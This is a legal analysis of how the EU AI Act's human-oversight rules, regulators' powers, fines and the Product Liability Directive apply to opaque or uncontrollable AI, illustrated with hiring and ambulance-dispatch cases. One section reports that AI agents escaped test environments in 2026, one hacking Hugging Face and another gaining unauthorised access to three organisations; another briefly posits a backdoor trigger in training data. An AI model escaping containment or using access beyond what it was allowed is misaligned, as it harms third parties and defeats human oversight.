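In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre advises telling overseers when to override and giving them data on their own performance. The second suggestion fits the evidence on feedback. AESIA suggests using deliberate mistakes in training, and a retailer could do this with its recruiters and show them afterwards which mistakes they missed.

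### Awareness of automation bias, or less of it

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14(4)(b), which requires keeping overseers aware of automation bias, is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat displaying a notice as enough to comply. They argue that, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, providers should have to take proportionate measures, based on current research, to make the bias less likely. They also think it plausible that deployers share this duty for the causes of the bias that they control.

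The wording favours the narrow reading. In an earlier opinion, the European Parliament called for safeguards to "overcome" automation bias, but the Act mentions only awareness of it. There is also a policy argument for caution, which Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge. Pressure to reduce automation bias could make overseers reject good outputs, which would harm the people affected. The hiring experiment shows this danger is real.

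But awareness alone has worked poorly in the experiments. Before the knee study, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the system completely. The 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards all denied that the AI had misled them. They knew that it made mistakes but did not think the problem applied to them. The professionals in Italy and Germany also received a warning.

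It is probably best to read point (b) as it stands and rely on paragraph 1 for the rest. A provider that displays a clear warning may have satisfied point (b). But if its overseers still accept most of the serious errors they are supposed to catch, the oversight is not effective and the provider breaches paragraph 1. This reading leads to nearly the same result as Laux and Ruschemeier's, without making "aware" mean "unbiased". Overseers need not be perfect, because the measures only have to be commensurate with the risks.

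Automation bias is difficult to prove after the event. A single wrong approval could have many causes, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine overseers' working conditions, the information they were given and the time stamps of their decisions. There is also often no agreed right answer. In one of their examples, a provider treats a hiring tool as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, it fails this test because the ratio is 75%. The employer might still consider the selection fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's threshold.

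A test before sale avoids much of this, because the provider can plant errors and so knows which scores are wrong. The software company could give recruiters 200 applications, 40 of them with faulty scores, and have a second group assess the same files without scores. It should record how many faulty scores the first group catches and how many sound ones they overturn, since a recruiter who rejects every score would catch every fault. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will require anything so costly for every high-risk system. They propose that harmonised standards at least refer to current research on how people work with AI.

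### The objection that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his 2022 argument that these policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people cannot, Green argues, the rules let agencies adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid accountability for the harm by pointing to the official who reviews its outputs. The official's presence also makes the algorithm look legitimate. Green's main concern is that the flawed system goes into use at all, whereas Elish's moral crumple zone concerns the unfairness to the operator.

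Defenders of human oversight can reply that it was never supposed to work alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar on human oversight, treats it as one layer of a larger system of risk management and accepts that it cannot address every risk. Oversight works only if errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and the available interventions have an effect. The AI Act has a similar structure. Its requirements on accuracy and training data apply however many people review the outputs, so a provider cannot legally justify selling an inaccurate model by saying that someone will check it.

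The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a nominal human reviewer. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that since the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring, a decision can still count as automated if it depends decisively on the machine's output, even when a person could have decided otherwise.

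The reply answers Green's objection as far as the text of the Act goes, but the objection still applies to how a provider accounts for overseers in its risk assessment. If the provider assumes how many errors they will catch instead of measuring it, the assessment can make a dangerous product look safe. A provider that assumed the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment would do as well as usual when the AI was wrong would have expected about 80% of their ratings to be correct, but only 20% were.

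## What regulators can order and fine

A provider's untested assumptions about the people who oversee its system can go unchallenged for years, because nobody outside the company examines most high-risk systems before they go on sale. According to the European Parliament and Council's Omnibus, biometric systems are the only Annex III use that can currently require a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against the law. The providers of the CV sorter and the emergency call system assess their own products.

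According to Recital 125 of the Act, the legislator limited outside assessment for an initial phase because professional certifiers had experience of product safety, but these systems pose different kinds of risk.

In a self-assessment, the software company checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies that it developed the product as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system in the EU database. The documentation must cover the oversight measures, but the company, which wants to sell the product, decides whether they are good enough. The CE marking on an opaque hiring tool shows only that its maker considers it compliant. An outside assessor might ask why one applicant scored 82 and another 71, and withhold the certificate if nobody could answer.

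### How a breach comes to light

After a system is sold, the authority depends largely on others to report problems. Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting data on how its system performs in use. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, according to *CHAPTER IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of these provisions.

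Incident reports are better at exposing uncontrollable designs than opaque ones. The dispatcher in the heart attack case knows the code looked wrong and that they could not change it. But if the CV sorter marks women down for taking maternity leave, and nobody can see why they score badly, neither company may ever realise it has an incident to report.

Complaints can fill part of this gap. Article 85, in the current text on Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* page, lets any person or organisation complain to the authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act. The complainant need not have suffered harm, so a trade union or a competitor could complain too. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle anyone to a decision. A rejected applicant will rarely know what the recruiter could see on the screen, but the recruiter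 does, and EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the Act.

Equality bodies and other public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can also ask for documents. Since the Omnibus, they send these requests to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary.

### What the authority can demand

The provider must give the authority full access to the system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as the authority needs them for its work. The authority can see the source code only if it makes a reasoned request and meets two conditions, listed on the European Commission's *Article 74* web page. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk AI, and it must have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found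 them insufficient.

Source code will rarely settle a dispute about an opaque model, because a reader cannot interpret the millions of learned numbers that produce the score, even if the program that runs the neural network is short and clear. The code is more useful for checking controls, such as whether the CV sorter discards the recruiter's changes when it recalculates the ranking overnight.

The authority may learn more by using the product. The EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, lets officials inspect without notice and obtain samples under a cover identity. Article 74 of the AI Act lets them do both remotely. An official could pose as a small retailer, submit 400 invented applications, override a ranking and press the stop button. This would expose a missing or useless control within a day. To find out whether recruiters can interpret the scores, the authority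 would need a trial with planted errors.

If the missing information concerns another firm's general-purpose model, an authority that has made every appropriate effort to get it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office must then supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of Article 75. The authority may therefore learn things that the model's supplier refused to tell the software company.

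### From corrective action to recall

The European Commission's *Article 79* web page describes the main procedure, which starts when an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority evaluates the system against the whole Act. If it finds a breach, it must order the company to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days, or less if the relevant product law sets a shorter limit. Withdrawal stops further sales, and a recall also takes the system out of service or disables it for customers who already have it.

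Fifteen working days might be enough to add a button that lets the dispatcher raise a call's priority, but probably not enough to replace a model that nobody can explain. The provider of an opaque system is therefore more likely to have to withdraw it or remove the part that causes the problem. For instance, the CV sorter could stop scoring applicants but still collect their applications.

The company must correct every affected system it has made available anywhere in the EU. If it does not act in time, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it, and notify the Commission and the other member states. If neither the Commission nor any other member state objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must restrict the system too. If one of them objects, the Commission decides. A single national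 authority can therefore get a system removed from the whole EU market, but the process is slow.

An authority can act under Article 83 without proving a breach of Article 14 if the CE marking, declaration of conformity, registration or technical documentation is missing. It first orders the provider to fix the problem and, if the problem persists, restricts the system or has it withdrawn or recalled, as the European Commission's *Article 83* page explains. This would be a quick way to deal with a provider that has no documentation, but it probably does not cover documentation that describes the oversight badly. Article 82 also allows an authority to order measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

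### How large the fine can be

A provider that fails to meet Article 14 can be fined under Article 16, which requires providers to ensure that their high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements. Article 99(4), which lists the breaches that lead to fines, includes Article 16 but not Article 14. Under the text in Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*, the maximum fine for breaching Article 16 is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a deployer that breaches Article 26. The Omnibus added Article 25's duties to share information and give assistance to the list, which may help a software company whose model supplier refuses to cooperate.

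Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A provider that invents an explanation for its model's scores to satisfy an inspector could face both fines.

For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. These are firms with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The Omnibus extended the rule to "small mid-caps", which the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as firms above that size with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

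Suppose a provider with a turnover of €2 billion breaches Article 14. The maximum fine is 3% of its turnover, or €60 million, because that is more than €15 million. For an independent firm with 120 staff and a turnover of €20 million, the lower amount applies, so the maximum fine is 3% of its turnover, or €600,000.

A smaller firm that belongs to a large group normally loses its status as a small firm, and the percentage for the fine then applies to the group's turnover, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*.

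| Provider | Maximum for breaching Article 14 | Maximum for misleading information |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover of €2 billion | €60 million | €20 million |
| Independent small firm, turnover of €20 million | €600,000 | €200,000 |
| The same firm, owned by a group with a turnover of €2 billion | €60 million | €20 million |

The actual fine can be much lower. Under Article 99(7), authorities must consider, among other things, how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, how many people it affected, the company's size, what it gained, whether it cooperated or reported its own breach, and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. In the heart attack case, the death and the obvious gap in the design would raise the fine, while reporting the incident promptly and adding an override would lower it.

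Article 99 of the Act lists intent and negligence as a factor in setting fines but does not expressly require either. The General Data Protection Regulation does the same, and in its 2023 *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment the Court of Justice held that authorities may fine only intentional or negligent infringements of that regulation. The Court would probably read the AI Act in the same way. This is unlikely to protect many providers of opaque systems from fines, because a company that never tested its product with recruiters can hardly argue that it could not have known they would misread the scores.

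An order to withdraw its only product could cost a small firm far more than €600,000. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a public deployer like the regional ambulance service may face no fine, depending on its country. National law also determines who imposes the fine, and in some countries a court does, according to DATUREX's copy of Article 99.

### Which authority acts, and how ready it is

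The responsible authority depends on the product and its use. Financial supervisors normally handle AI that banks use in their financial services, such as credit-scoring systems. Data protection authorities, or bodies that meet the same conditions, handle AI used in law enforcement, migration and justice. The existing authorities for regulated products such as medical devices normally handle the AI in them. Each country chooses which authority handles the CV sorter.

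The AI Office, instead of a national authority, supervises a system if the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The AI Office would therefore supervise an AI developer that sold a hiring agent based on its own model, while a retailer using the agent would still be supervised by its national authority. Exceptions include Annex I products and critical infrastructure. The Omnibus lets the AI Office order a company to explain its system, and impose penalty payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day it defies certain orders.

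Many national authorities started late. Member states had to designate them, along with a single point of contact, by 2 August 2025. In March 2026 the Commission listed contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. A country missing from the list may still have chosen an authority, and others have probably done so since. Delays in some member states were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, so Cooley seems to have been too optimistic about those states when it told companies in July that enforcement bodies were already operational.

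The postponement means the slower countries do not have to enforce Article 14 until December 2027. Even then, a newly appointed authority may find it much easier to check that a declaration of conformity exists than to test whether recruiters can oversee a ranking model. But a weak authority at home won't necessarily protect a provider, because an authority in any country where it sells the system can act.

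### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The most prominent enforcement of the Act so far concerns AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office found the documents that both companies had volunteered insufficient and asked them for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies and, citing Bloomberg, that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

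Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said of the inquiries that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The Commission is acting under the rules for general-purpose models, which it has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Her wording resembles Article 14, but that article covers systems intended for high-risk uses and does not apply yet. Under the Act, as marked up by Osborne Clarke, providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. Fines for breaking these rules can also reach 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but Article 101, which governs them, expressly requires intent or negligence.

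Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, and the agents were still being tested. The Commission can reply that Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development. Whatever the Commission decides, the case will not show what a recruiter or dispatcher must be able to do under Article 14.

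Some politicians want tougher enforcement. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, was dissatisfied with enforcement. One of Voss's complaints was that companies do too little to avoid losing control of their models.

### What a regulator's finding is worth in court

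If an authority found that the CV sorter breached Article 14, the decision would help an applicant who later sued, but the court would not necessarily have to follow it. The AI Act has no equivalent of the rule in EU competition law that a national authority's final decision that a company broke the rules binds that country's courts when victims claim damages. The weight of the finding therefore depends on national procedural law. Judges will probably treat a well-reasoned decision as strong evidence that the company can try to rebut. National judges have less freedom to depart from a decision of the AI Office, because only the EU's own courts can declare an EU decision invalid.

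Other EU laws help some claimants. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider any recall or other safety intervention by an authority. In collective actions for consumers, the parties can use a final decision from any member state as evidence of the infringement. That could help people wrongly refused credit by a bank's system, but it is less likely to help job applicants, who are not usually consumers.

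A finding proves the breach, but the claimant must prove the rest of the claim, including that the breach caused the harm. The heart attack victim's family would have to show that an override would have brought an ambulance in time to save him. An applicant could show that nobody understood the scores and still not know whether a fair ranking would have led to an interview.

Claimants may also struggle to get the evidence behind the decision. The AI Office must publish its decisions, including the company's name and any penalty, but it must protect confidential information and may use what it collects in an investigation only for the purposes of the Act. It can also close a case without deciding whether there was a breach, by making the company's promises to improve binding. A claimant then has a published list of changes to the product but cannot rely on a finding of breach.

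The lack of a finding does not prove that a system complied, since the authority may never have examined it. An injured person who waits for the authority to act may miss the deadline to sue, because a complaint under Article 85 does not in itself pause the time limit. A company that admits a breach early can reduce its fine, but the admission may later help someone claim damages.

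## Strict liability for a defective product

The heart attack victim's family can sue without waiting for a regulator or proving that anyone at the software company was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay compensation when a defect in their product kills or injures someone, damages private property or destroys private data. This will usually be the easiest way to get damages for physical harm.

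The Directive replaces rules from 1985 that left it unclear whether software was a product. It covers products first sold or used in the EU after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply to older ones. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither law. The European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), a correction from May, closed this gap.

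### What counts as a product, and who is liable

Software is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Courts should treat a provider under the AI Act as a manufacturer, according to Recital 13 in the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), cited here in the version prepared for signature.

Information is not a product, and the company behind the emergency call system might argue that a priority code is only information. That argument should fail because the system also sent the ambulance. The argument would be stronger for a company whose chatbot only gave bad first-aid advice.

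The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, and the victim cannot sue the original developers under the Directive.

The maker of a defective component is liable as well. Components include software, and online services that the product needs to work, so a firm that supplies the underlying AI model over the internet can be sued. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The AI Act requires non-EU providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU, so victims should normally have someone there to sue. A distributor is liable only if the victim cannot identify one of these companies in the EU and the distributor fails to name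 one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

The ambulance service is not liable under the Directive just because it used the system. It would count as a manufacturer if it developed a system for its own use, or if it substantially modified one outside the original manufacturer's control and then put it into service. If its technicians disabled a working override with their own code, the family could probably sue the service as a manufacturer. The service could defend itself by proving that the harm came from a part it had not changed.

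### Which harm the Directive covers

Only individuals can recover their losses, and only for types of harm on a closed list. The list includes death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. Damage to property is also covered, except damage to the defective product itself or to property used exclusively for work.

Owners can also claim for destroyed or corrupted data, unless they used it for professional purposes. This exclusion is wider than the one for property. If the emergency system gives a house fire too low a priority, the owner can claim for a laptop used both for work and at home, but not for client files stored on it. The owner can claim for lost family photos, though there may be no loss to compensate if the owner can restore them from a free backup.

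A successful claimant recovers all financial losses resulting from the harm, such as medical and funeral costs or lost income. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The minimum loss of €500 for property claims no longer applies (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), and countries cannot cap the total.

Financial loss, discrimination or a privacy breach does not trigger strict liability by itself. A rejected job applicant could in theory claim for depression if a doctor certifies it and it affects their general health. They would still have to show that the hiring software was less safe than people can expect. A court may well doubt that the safety of such software includes protecting applicants' mental health.

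### How a court decides whether a product is defective

Under Article 7 of the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The standard is what the public at large can expect, not what one patient or one ambulance service expects.

In the heart attack case, the family may have a stronger argument against the system's design than against the wrong priority code. Dispatchers misjudge calls too, so if the company proves that its system misses fewer heart attacks than they do, a single mistake does not show that the system is less safe than people can expect. But the design gave a dispatcher who suspected a heart attack no way to act on that suspicion, and the company cannot answer that complaint by showing that the codes are accurate on average.

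The family could also argue that the very purpose of the system is to prevent deaths. If a product is meant to prevent harm, a court must take into account whether it failed to do so, as when a smoke alarm fails to sound. The company would reply that its product allocates scarce ambulances, and that no allocation can save everyone.

A warning in the manual does not make a defective product safe. Recital 31 also counts what a machine operator does when they lose concentration as foreseeable use. A provider that relies on a dispatcher to catch every wrong code over a 12-hour shift may therefore have a defective product even if the override works. The experiments on automation bias would help the family because they make it hard to argue that such lapses are unforeseeable.

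The court must consider the effect of a system's ability to learn after sale. According to Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. If the emergency system learned from past journeys to give lower priority to calls from remote villages, the company could not defend itself by saying that nobody had programmed it to do so.

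The court normally judges a product's safety as of the date of first sale, but if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, the court uses the date that control ends. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. For software on the company's own servers, this can last for the system's whole life.

### Getting evidence from the manufacturer

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the manufacturer holds most of the evidence about an AI system. Under Article 9 of the Directive, if a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible and requests disclosure, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds.

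The family could show that its claim is plausible with the recording of the call, the ambulance's arrival time and a medical report. It could then ask the court to order disclosure of the system's log, the company's risk assessment, its test results for heart attack calls and any internal discussion of an override. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, so the family could not demand all of the company's emails. The court can order disclosure of trade secrets, but it can restrict who sees the documents or attends the hearing.

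Judges can also require evidence in a form that is easy to understand. Under Recital 42, the evidence to be disclosed includes documents that the defendant must create by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. The company might therefore have to turn thousands of log entries into a readable timeline of the call.

But the company does not have to disclose knowledge it lacks. If nobody there knows why the model chose code 4, the company can comply by handing over the logs and test results and saying that it doesn't know.

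The Directive's disclosure rules also do not cover evidence held by third parties. If the ambulance service has the recording and the family has not sued it, whether the family can get a copy depends on national law. National law also governs disclosure before a case starts.

### When the court presumes a defect or a causal link

The Directive's Article 10 lets claimants replace some of the proof with presumptions. The manufacturer can rebut every one of them.

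| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | How the manufacturer can respond |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | It did not hold the evidence, or the product was safe |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm suffered | Defect | It complied, the requirement concerns another risk, or the product was safe anyway |
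| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | Defect | There was no such malfunction, or something else caused the harm |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link | Something else caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Proof is not that difficult, the claim is unlikely, or the evidence disproves it |

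A missing override could trigger the presumption that a product is defective if it breaches safety requirements. The family would have to show that the dispatcher could not change the priority code, that Article 14(4)(d) requires the system to allow such changes, and that Article 14 is meant to prevent risks to health. If the court agrees, it must presume that the system was defective. The company could rebut this by proving that the dispatcher had another reliable way to redirect crews, but the dispatcher in this case had none.

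Recital 46 also applies the presumption of defectiveness to products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation. An emergency system that keeps no log, contrary to Article 12 of the AI Act, could therefore be presumed defective even if nobody can reconstruct what went wrong. Without such a rule, a company could benefit from keeping no records.

The presumption for an obvious malfunction is less useful in claims about AI. The EU's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A system that gave every caller code 5 for an hour would probably count as an obvious malfunction, but it takes medical knowledge to see that a single code 4 was wrong.

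An opaque design is more likely to lead to the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove. Suppose the dispatcher had an override but took over halfway through the call, saw only the code and left it unchanged. The family now has to show that the system itself was unsafe, and nobody can explain its decision. The court would work through Article 10(4) of the Directive in this order:

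1. It considers what the company has disclosed. Full disclosure does not prevent the presumption if the difficulty remains.
2. It asks whether proof is excessively difficult. Recital 48 mentions machine learning, and cases in which the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The family must argue that the difficulty exists but need not prove it, or explain the technology.
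3. It asks whether a defect is likely. An expert might replay 200 recorded heart attack calls and find that the system gives 36 of them code 4 or 5, while experienced dispatchers do so for only 10.
4. If those results satisfy the court, it presumes the defect. It can presume the causal link in the same way if that is also too difficult to prove and likely.

The company can challenge the expert's sample, show that newer tests give better results, or prove that a bad phone line made the symptoms inaudible. But it can't explain why its model chose code 4, which now makes it harder for the company to defend itself. Under ordinary rules of proof, the family would have lost because of the same opacity.

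The Directive gives no percentage for "likely", but Recital 48 makes clear that it is less than the high degree of probability that national courts often demand. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's survey from June 2026, reports that a business group has asked the Commission for guidance on these presumptions. Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which would help claimants. But Article 3 forbids countries to go further than the Directive unless it allows them to, so this wording may not survive a legal challenge.

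### Whether Article 14 counts as a product safety requirement

The presumption for breaches of safety requirements helps the family only if Article 14 is a "mandatory product safety requirement". The Directive does not name the AI Act in this context, though Recital 46 gives the EU's general product safety regulation as an example. A manufacturer could argue that Article 14 does not qualify because it is about what people can do and protects fundamental rights as well as safety.

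Article 14 of the AI Act probably counts as a safety requirement under the Product Liability Directive when the harm is physical. Human oversight works only if a person acts, but so does a machine's stop button, which is clearly a safety feature. The AI Act also follows the pattern of product safety law. Recital 46 of the Directive supports this reading too, because it refers to logging, which the AI Act is one of the laws to require. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) also treats the AI Act as a possible source of safety requirements under the Directive. No court has decided the question.

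The requirement must also be "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered". This is easy to show for the emergency system, because Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health and the patient died. An applicant with depression would find it much harder to link the breach to the harm, because the main risk from the CV sorter is discrimination.

Even on this view, some breaches will be hard to prove. A missing override is easy to show, but the parties could argue for years over whether an explanation was "appropriate and proportionate". If the provider followed a harmonised standard that the EU had cited, the claimant would first have to overcome the presumption of conformity. However, a product that meets every legal requirement can still be defective if it is less safe than the public can expect.

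A breach of Article 26 of the AI Act by the ambulance service does not trigger the presumption, because the presumption concerns a product that does not comply and Article 26 regulates how an organisation uses the product.

### Systems sold before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply

The Product Liability Directive covers new products almost a year before Article 14 applies to any system. If the company had launched the same emergency system in March 2027, the family could have sued under the Directive but could not have used a breach of Article 14 to establish a presumption of defect. Article 14 would already have been law, but it would not yet have bound the company, so it would not have been mandatory in the ordinary sense.

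The gap remains for that system after December 2027, because the AI Act exempts older models until their design changes significantly. The table applies to systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as emergency dispatch.

| First sale of the system | Product liability rules | Presumption based on Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9 December 2026 | 1985 rules | No |
| 9 December 2026 to 1 December 2027 | New Directive | No, unless the AI Act later applies to the system |
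| From 2 December 2027 | New Directive | Probably, for physical harm |

The AI Act can start to apply to an older system. If the emergency system is intended for public authorities, for example, it must comply by 2 August 2030, so a death that September could support the presumption even though the system dates from March 2027. If a court objected that the product was lawful when the company sold it, the reply would be that the company was obliged to make it comply before the death occurred.

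A large update can also bring a system from before December 2026 under the new Directive. Recital 39 treats a substantially modified product as new, and Recital 40 applies this to software updates and continuous learning. It is less clear when a system that learns a little every day has changed enough to count as new.

During the gap, the family can still use the other presumptions, and it can argue that people were entitled to expect an override in 2027 whether or not the AI Act required one. It could cite the published text of Article 14, and the company could reply that lawmakers had postponed the duty. The family has the better argument if the missing feature is a control as basic as raising a call's priority, but the company might win if it is a detailed explanation of each code.

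Marketing can weaken the company's position further. A court must consider how the manufacturer presented its product, so a company that advertised its system in 2027 as "ready for the AI Act" would struggle to argue that nobody could expect the system to meet Article 14.

The gap matters less for AI in products such as medical devices. The AI Act's rules for these products start only in August 2028, but the products already have their own binding safety laws, and breaching one can trigger the presumption today.

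### When the defect was impossible to discover

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Under Recital 52, this standard is objective and based on the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a small firm cannot defend itself by arguing that its own engineers had not read the research.

For an uncontrollable design, this defence is nearly hopeless, because the company could have discovered the missing override by looking at the dispatcher's screen.

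The provider of an opaque model could argue that no known method would have revealed that the model misreads jaw pain, since no one can interpret its inner workings. But the defence fails if someone could have found the defect, even if they could not have explained it. A test with a few dozen recordings of atypical heart attacks would probably have exposed the problem. The provider also knew that its model might contain faults it could not see. In 2001, when the 1985 rules still applied in England, the High Court rejected a similar defence in a case about blood infected with hepatitis C. The suppliers knew of the risk, and the court held them liable although they had no way of detecting the virus in a particular bag.

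The time at which the defect had to be undiscoverable also favours claimants. Article 11 of the Directive refers to the date of sale "or" the period of the manufacturer's control, which a company could read as letting it choose. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which makes more sense for software. If researchers publish a test in May 2028 that reveals the defect, and the system can still be updated by the company, the company should not escape liability for a death in July.

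The defence could succeed if someone had planted a hidden trigger in the training data, the trigger set off the wrong code, and no method known anywhere before the accident could have found it. Even then, the family could cite Recital 32 against the defence, because the company chose a design that could behave unexpectedly. Recitals cannot override the article, so the outcome is uncertain.

Countries can, within limits, exclude the defence. According to Faegre Drinker, Finland planned to exclude it, as its previous law did, while Germany's bill kept it except for genetically engineered products.

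Two other defences are narrow. A manufacturer can plead that the defect arose only after sale, but not if it came from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. It can also plead that the defect was due to compliance with the law, but only if a law forced it to build the product in a dangerous way. No law required the manufacturer to leave out the override.

### When several parties contributed to the harm

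If several companies are liable under the Directive for the same harm, the victim can claim the whole amount from any one of them. The company that pays can then seek recourse under national law, which means recovering shares from the others. A contract between the companies can't reduce what the victim receives.

Under Article 13 of the Directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not fall because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. Suppose the emergency system had an override but displayed misleading codes, and a tired dispatcher failed to use it. If the misleading display made the product defective, the company still owes the family full compensation and cannot deduct 40% for the dispatcher's inattention.

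The company can still argue that the product was not defective. If the screen showed a clear warning and the dispatcher had ample time to react, a court might find that the system was as safe as people can expect and that only the dispatcher was at fault. Article 13 would not help the family then, because it protects only victims of defective products.

A court can also reduce compensation if the victim was at fault. A caller in an emergency would rarely be at fault, but an overseer can be the victim too. If a nurse overseeing a surgical robot ignored an alarm and the robot injured her hand, the manufacturer could ask the court to reduce her damages.

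### Dividing the loss in the emergency-call case

In the heart attack case, the company launched its system in January 2028, so both the Directive and Article 14 apply. The breach of Article 14 should give the family the presumption of defect, and the company has nothing to rebut it with. The harder question is whether the missing override caused the death.

The family can rely on the presumption that a defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect. Courts are to judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, and there may be few involving AI dispatch. But doctors know well what delay does to heart attack patients, and the dispatcher can testify that they would have raised the priority. The company's best chance is medical evidence that the man would have died even if an ambulance had arrived within ten minutes. If the evidence is inconclusive, the result depends on the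 national standard of proof. French courts, for example, sometimes compensate for the loss of a chance of survival.

Suppose the investigation also finds that another firm's speech recognition component dropped the words "jaw pain" from the transcript, and that the court sets total damages at €600,000. The speech firm is liable to the family if its component was defective and made the whole system defective. If the missing override had been the only defect, the speech firm would owe nothing, because it did not design the dispatcher's controls.

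The family can collect the full €600,000 from the software company. In a separate dispute, a court might assign 60% of the responsibility to the software company, 25% to the speech firm and 15% to the ambulance service. The Directive has no formula for dividing responsibility, so these shares are invented. Any claim against the ambulance service would rest on national law, and some countries might not allow it.

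| Situation | Software company | Speech firm | Ambulance service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company recovers every share | €360,000 | €150,000 | €90,000 |
| It cannot recover from the speech firm | €510,000 | €0 | €90,000 |
| It cannot recover from the ambulance service | €450,000 | €150,000 | €0 |
| It cannot recover from either | €600,000 | €0 | €0 |

The second row can result from the company's own contract. If the speech firm was a micro or small enterprise when it supplied the component, the Directive expressly allows the software company to waive its right of recourse. For larger suppliers, national contract law governs such waivers. A provider that builds on a large developer's AI model should check the standard terms for a limit on liability, which could leave the provider paying for the model's defects.

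The family has three years to sue, starting from the day it knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was liable. If the system was opaque, that day may come long after the death. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on sale, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### National law in December 2026

Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and several large countries looked unlikely to be ready.

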